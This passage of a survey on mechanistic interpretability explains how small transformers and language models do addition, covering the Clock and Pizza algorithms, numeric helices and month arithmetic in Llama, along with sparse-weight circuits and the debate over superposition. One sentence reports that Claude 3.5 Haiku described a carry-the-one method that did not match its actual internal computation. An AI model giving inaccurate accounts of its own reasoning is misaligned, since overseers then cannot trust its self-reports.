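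The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements. The researchers do not know whether assistant training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

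## Addition in small networks and in language models

Researchers understand small transformers that only add numbers far better than they understand any language model. These small networks turn numbers into angles and add the angles. Language models also store numbers partly as angles, but they learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Researchers disagree about whether language models follow an algorithm or rely on many narrow rules. The most detailed recent evidence suggests that both descriptions can fit the same neurons.

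### Numbers as angles

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted its training examples but could not add other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

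Nanda and colleagues worked out the following algorithm from the trained network:

1. The embedding matrix gives each number n the coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. This spaces the 113 numbers evenly around a circle.
2. Attention heads and MLP neurons add the angles of a and b using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

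sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which equals 1 if c is the right remainder and is smaller otherwise.

4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results to get the logit of c.

No step divides by 113, because a sum that goes past 113 simply comes round the circle again.

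Suppose the network has to add 5 and 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. One step around the circle is then 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the coordinates of 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The scores for all the candidates, with a second frequency added, are:

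| Candidate answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. The second frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, so 1 and 3 are no longer next to 2, and with both frequencies the margin grows to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a margin of about 0.0015.

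### How well the algorithm fits the network

The embedding matrix had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The sines and cosines of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along these directions. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

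Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with short formulas, each using a single frequency. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by 3%. This is a stricter test than faithfulness, because the network has to run on the formula's output instead of the neuron's.

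Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers follow its development during training. They measured how well the network performed using only the five frequencies, and how well it performed on its training examples with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples. Between then and about pass 9,400, it came to depend on the five frequencies, although its test loss barely changed. The test loss fell only afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. The circuit had therefore formed well before the sudden jump in test accuracy.

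The account left unclear how MLP neurons, which only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero (ReLU), could do the multiplication that step 2 requires. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses mathematically how two-layer networks without attention use such neurons to add.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and described another algorithm for the same task. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with fixed attention weights. A network with fixed attention weights cannot use attention to multiply, so before the MLP block it can only add the vectors for the two numbers.

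Adding the vectors gives the same direction as their midpoint, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which thin slice of the disc the midpoint is in. ReLU neurons can do this because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which doubles the half-angle in the formula. The two algorithms produce different logits:

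Clock: logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2. At k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet.

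When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain values of a − b. With three circles its accuracy reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The ordinary transformer did not show this dependence on a − b, and it reached 100% with three circles.

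Zhong and colleagues could make networks switch from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm by gradually increasing the strength of attention. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. These results cover only networks whose number vectors formed clean circles, which was true of about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions for later study.

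### One algorithm at a more abstract level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

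A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so the theorem cannot help directly. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency picks out a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. In the table above, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups.

They also calculate how many frequencies this takes. Let n be the modulus and m the number of randomly chosen frequencies. The right answer's score is then m, and with probability at least ρ it leads every rival by more than δm if

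m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so a much larger modulus needs only a few more frequencies. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with n.

McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In most settings, they could replace neurons with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy. Beyond the first layer, however, the transformers also needed waves in a + b, as in the Clock. McCracken and colleagues could not explain why networks with one hidden layer and no learned number vectors use every available frequency.

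Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally in practice. They analysed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouping the first-layer neurons by frequency. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to each group formed a flat disc, the shape expected from the Pizza algorithm. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

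The more abstract description covers both types of network but omits information needed for some predictions. For example, predicting which sums a network will get wrong with only one circle left requires knowing whether its answers depend on a − b.

### Combining permutations

The same kind of dispute arose over a harder task, in which a network must combine two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects into one. There are 120 such permutations, and unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs matters.

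Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) propose that networks store such matrices, multiply them and compare the product with every possible answer. The Clock would be a special case in which the matrices are rotations. In their main network, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

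Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each "matrix" is just 1 or −1. Instead, neurons seemed to sort permutations into sets, such as all those that put a certain object in a certain place. A neuron's two inputs cancel out if the combined permutation is in the neuron's set, so when the neuron fires, the network can rule that set out. 25 such sets are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

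A single ReLU neuron fails to rule out some of the permutations it should, because ReLU sets negative totals to zero. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should make the neurons better detectors. The loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly but not explained how they work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, each neuron belongs to a larger set whose outputs add up to a score that depends only on how the candidate answer differs from the right one.

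Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. A good account should let the program prove a high minimum in less time than it takes to try every input. The program based on their own account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For most of the others it could guarantee nothing, and many of these networks deviated from the account. The program based on Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have translated that account too pessimistically.

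They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which that account could not be right. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so passing these tests had been weak evidence for the account. Two groups published incompatible algorithms for the same task, even though the networks were small enough to test on every input.

A mechanism can look complicated only because of how researchers describe its inputs. Earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime found that networks seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which a network can do with a Clock.

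### Many narrow rules in language models

Language models do ordinary rather than modular arithmetic, and no one trained them specifically for it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The prompts were short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =".

Activation patching revealed a circuit in which a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the main one studied, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness was measured only on problems the model had answered correctly, so the figure does not show whether the circuit explains the model's mistakes.

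About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later MLP blocks were enough for high faithfulness. Many responded to patterns that a person can recognise. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others might respond when both numbers are odd, or when one is in a certain range. Each match gives the right answer only a small boost, but a problem such as 226 − 68 matches several patterns at once, and together the boosts make 158 the most likely answer.

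Nikankin and colleagues then compared each neuron's activity with lists of problems that fit a rule. If the overlap was greater than 0.6, they counted the neuron as following that rule. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or memorised answers.

### Number helices and Claude's two paths

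In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that the models use an algorithm instead. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number *a* by its position along a straight line, which increases with *a*, and its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. They propose that the models build a helix for *a* + *b* from those for *a* and *b*, much as the Clock algorithm adds angles.

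On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 corresponds to 95. An error of 10 degrees would shift the result by almost 3 units on the period-100 circle, but by less than a third of a unit on the period-10 circle. The long period is therefore useful for the approximate size of the answer and the short one for its last digit.

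According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, MLP blocks 14 to 18 in GPT-J build the helix for a + b, and blocks 19 to 27 and a few attention heads use it to produce the answer. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the activations at the final position better than 27 dimensions chosen by a standard statistical method. This is good evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence that they use the Clock method to compute it, because a model could compute the sum another way and still store it as a helix.

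Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour in the attribution graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums of about 92. On the other path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths lead to 95.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum, such as where the year of a journal article can be calculated from its volume number. But when asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph covers a single sum, so it does not show how much of Haiku's arithmetic uses the same circuit.

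### Adding months as numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 into February. Many language models arrange the months in a circle, as they do the days of the week, so a model could instead move six steps around a circle of twelve, which is how the small networks add.

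To find where this happens, they searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, copying their contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". At the final position, this worked in more than 95% of cases just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after that block, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, but the answer could now be swapped. The same happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, which suggests this block does the addition in all four tasks.

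They then patched between tasks. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum typically made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases across all the month questions and never made the model output a month. In the other direction, copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months produced "February" about as reliably as the model normally answers such questions.

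The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the block to zero lowered accuracy only to 86%, and most of the extra errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow in the same plane, and its activity sets the arrow's length. The sum of these arrows points to the answer's position on that group's circle. For 18 + 4, the period-5 and period-10 neurons both point to 2, while the period-20 neurons rule out 12. The two period-2 neurons indicate whether the answer is odd or even. Without them, the model gives more probability to the numbers on either side of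 the correct answer.

The circles also affect the model's answers. Feucht and colleagues located them using only ordinary sums, then changed the angles during questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed to match the new angles, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, so other information probably also contributes to the answers.

### One computation or two?

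One of the period-5 neurons shows how a narrow rule can be part of an algorithm. In questions about hours, it combines a signal for starting times that are multiples of 5 with a signal for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, this rule looks much like those in the "bag of heuristics". The neuron's role in the addition becomes clear only from the direction of its arrow and the other neurons in its group.

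The accounts may also describe different stages of the computation. In the Llama models, the sum is available from about layer 16 or 18. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, so it could be reading a sum that earlier layers computed and helping to turn it into a token. That would fit GPT-J, where later blocks read the helix that earlier ones built. No one has yet tested this by following the same neurons through both stages.

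Claude Haiku's two paths are also consistent with this account. Estimating the size of a sum resembles what components with long periods do, and finding the last digit is what a component with a period of 10 does. Because a transcoder has only a few features active at a time, it may split one continuous rotation into separate cases, such as "6 plus 9". But Haiku could equally have a real lookup table for pairs of digits, and we can't tell which from the graph alone.

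Nikankin and colleagues, however, describe the heuristics as unrelated rules that each contribute a little to the right answer, whereas the 28 neurons work in coordinated groups. They also found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, so an account of addition may reveal little about multiplication or division. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, with numbers up to 100. For sums in that range, the evidence from the 28 neurons favours an algorithm whose parts look like heuristics, but a collection of narrower rules is still a reasonable description of the rest of arithmetic.

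### What carries over from small networks

Studying small networks helped researchers know what to look for in language models, where they also found circles, several periods used together, and neurons that specialise in one period. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same periodic mechanism in a small model that has to look up the values of variables before adding them. The model seems to use the same circuit for addition whether the prompt contains numbers or letters that stand for them.

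But the small networks were a poor guide to how a language model answers questions about months. Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of months but does not use it for the addition. The periods it adds with suit decimal numbers, while the small networks' frequencies were largely arbitrary. Feucht and colleagues also found that the model could not do explicit modular arithmetic with a modulus of 7, 12 or 24. It answers 82% of the month questions correctly when the offset is at most twelve, and most of its errors occur when the answer passes the end of the year, a step that rotation around a circle of months would have handled automatically.

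The difference probably comes partly from training. A network trained only on sums modulo 113 benefits from building the wrap-around into its number vectors, whereas a language model's training text is full of decimal numbers, and the model can reuse one way of adding them.

Circles are common but not inevitable, and whether they form also depends partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studies models trained from scratch to add. When an answer spans several three-digit tokens, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles form. When the answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and whether circles form depends on the training method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which traces addition through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B, cites earlier work that found attention heads for carrying digits and layers that add column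 by column in other models.

Finding an algorithm gives at least some reason to expect correct answers to new problems. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues this for Llama's addition circuit, provided that the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the answer. The second condition can easily fail, as the month questions show. When Llama incorrectly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", patching its internal result into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of cases. The addition had often worked, and the error came in converting the total back into a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

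## Sparse-weight networks and single neurons as units of analysis

The size of a circuit depends partly on which units the researcher uses as nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement using two kinds of node. The circuit was about 100 times larger when the nodes were the entries of each MLP block's output vector than when they were the neurons inside the block. A likely reason is that each neuron has its own non-linear function, which makes training more likely to give it a separate role. Each output entry is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the block, so the role of one neuron is spread across thousands of entries.

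Transcoders get their units from a second network that only approximates the first. Two other approaches avoid this approximation. OpenAI has trained models in which almost all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic have returned to using the neurons of ordinary models as units, an approach most of the field had given up on.

### Why researchers moved away from neurons

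The neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars was an early sign that single neurons can be hard to interpret, and neurons in language models looked harder still. Cammarata describes two results from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that disputes the usual reading of this history. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature learned by a sparse autoencoder scored 12. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

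Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, offered an explanation. For example, a network with two neurons can store three features by giving each one a direction in the plane of the two neurons, 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative errors to zero. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come through at half strength.

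Most properties of a text are rare, so such clashes seldom happen, but neither neuron now stands for one feature. Any features that seldom coincide could share the space, so the combination found in a given neuron may be arbitrary and reveal little about what the network is doing. If networks do this on a large scale, an analyst has to recover the feature directions before studying circuits. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders try to do this.

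### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, started from the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled one with few connections. They tried to directly train a network closer to the larger one. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream. If each neuron can use only a few entries, it is harder for the network to spread a concept over many of them.

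Gao and colleagues trained models resembling GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually lowered the number until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also limited the activations that could be non-zero at once to about one in four.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they trained on/off switches, one for each node, to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Switched-off nodes were held at their average value over the training text. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token.

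The nodes are much smaller than the attention heads in the name-picking circuit. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one entry of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is one non-zero weight.

### Closing quotation marks and brackets

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

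1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the final token. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value that of a single mark.

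The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore hopeful that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some, but not all, of its nodes kept the same meaning across the whole training text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention channel marks every opening bracket, and a head averages these marks over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds it.

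The circuit averages open brackets over the context, so the same number of brackets gives a smaller value in a longer list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. A model that works this way should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model made this error, and so did dense models of similar capability. Placing an unmatched bracket in a code comment before a flat list caused the opposite error, in which the flat list is mistaken for a nested one. Because the circuit was used to predict failures on prompts unlike those used to find it, these results are better evidence for the circuit than a high faithfulness score.

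The bracket circuit, however, is less self-contained. Its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out 59 other channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

### What sparsity costs

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the model needed them. But size is only a rough measure of how understandable a circuit is. The researchers fully worked through three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

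Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, lists the same obstacle. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3 and find circuits that also occur in larger models.

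They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate activations between the two models at each layer. Part of the training used mixed runs, which switch from one model to the other partway through and should still give the dense model's predictions.

In one test, the researchers took a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model can therefore use information along the translated directions. It may still compute that information differently, since training had pushed the sparse model's activations to match the dense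 model's.

### Circuits created by pruning

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on three language tasks. On two of them, sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, which involved question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

Drori then invented a task that no model would have learned. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a male name, and "when" after one opening with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to switch off is a kind of training, and with enough nodes to choose from, it can produce behaviour that the original model lacks.

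Some circuits for real tasks were also misleading. In one circuit, the original model's attention head attended to the name, while the pruned model's head attended equally to all tokens and relied on values that were large only at names. One node was positive at male names in the original model but negative at female names in the pruned one.

The clearest test used sentences that mentioned two people, in which the pronoun had to match the gender of the first one mentioned. During pruning, the two always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases.

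Drori replaced switched-off nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had used averages. Averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. Drori therefore concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is. The 16-fold reduction is harder to interpret until someone repeats the comparison with a method that avoids these errors. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

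### Describing a single weight

Pruning starts from a task chosen by the researcher. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead asked when a single weight matters across ordinary text. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe these cases. They tested each description by restoring the weight only where the function applied:

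recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If the loss is 2.00 in the intact model, 2.10 without the weight, and 2.02 with the weight restored only where the description applies, recovery is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. The researchers also restored the weight everywhere except where the description applied, which should recover little if the description is right. A description passed if recovery was at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and if the description applied to no more than half of all token positions.

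| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. The gap between sparse and dense models is large and does not depend on pruning. Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no short description that worked reliably. The reliable descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

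### Limiting activations instead

Another approach is to keep the weights dense but let only a few neurons be active at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, of which only the 8 most active could contribute at any token. A language model described 100 neurons and then used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from passages that did not. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons, compared with 60.5% for those of a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for those of a dense model with the same number of neurons.

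On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability that the model gave to "eat". For 14 of 15 further prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons reached this level, and the median was 12. Sparsity seems to require fewer extra resources here than in Gao and colleagues' models. A fitted formula suggests that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the same loss requires an MLP block only about 2.3 times wider. The formula comes from very small models and simple stories, so it may not hold for large language models.

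### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues found compact circuits without changing how the model was trained. They ranked neurons with RelP, which resembles edge attribution patching but gets more reliable gradients by freezing attention patterns, normalisation scales and part of each neuron's non-linear function. They ran the final tests on the original model, with nothing frozen. On subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance.

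A small set of neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness. The important neurons can also differ from one input to the next.

They then traced how the chat version of the model answered the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the answer as expected for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

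Picking neurons by their descriptions tends to produce a readable diagram but leaves the other 234 neurons unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their later system, ADAG, groups and labels the neurons automatically.

A commenter on Drori's post suspects that neuron-level studies may have the same problem as pruning. In a large network, a researcher can ablate many important parts whose effects cancel out, leaving a small circuit that appears sufficient. The commenter had not checked this but suggested ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by attribution instead of training switches to solve the task, so their circuits may be less vulnerable than Drori's.

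### The dispute over superposition

Nick Cammarata co-wrote "Zoom In", which introduced the example of a car feature spreading across dog neurons. In an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, he argues that he and his co-authors misinterpreted it. They interpreted the network as storing the car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

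Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer, but now judges 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the essay, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated things. Larger networks divided these categories among several neurons.

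He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to cover related cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains the original sequence. The trained neuron may look arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen these steps, although each had a reason.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He cautions that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

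The central disagreement is therefore about why things share a neuron. Under superposition, they share it because they rarely interfere, while Cammarata expects a connection between them that an analyst can find. His account is difficult to test after the fact, since people can find some connection between almost any two things. Following neurons through training is a better test because it shows whether each new case grew out of an earlier one. Retraining InceptionV1 shows that a network of this size does not need tangled neurons, but this result for one image classifier does not establish whether the same is true of language models.

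Networks can also mix features heavily. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP block to imitate their sparse one, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the original neurons. Training the block to compress a known set of features may have forced this mixing, so the experiment doesn't show how much mixing happens in ordinary training.

Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

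### What Goodfire measured in Qwen3.6

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports more systematic tests of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and only some experts process each token.

The researchers first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in every run, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2 nats, this increase would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. Most neurons therefore contribute little at any given moment. But different neurons may matter for different texts, so the result does not mean that 92.2% of them could be removed permanently. The average loss can also rise only slightly even if a few difficult predictions become much worse. A neuron that is seldom active may still be hard to interpret.

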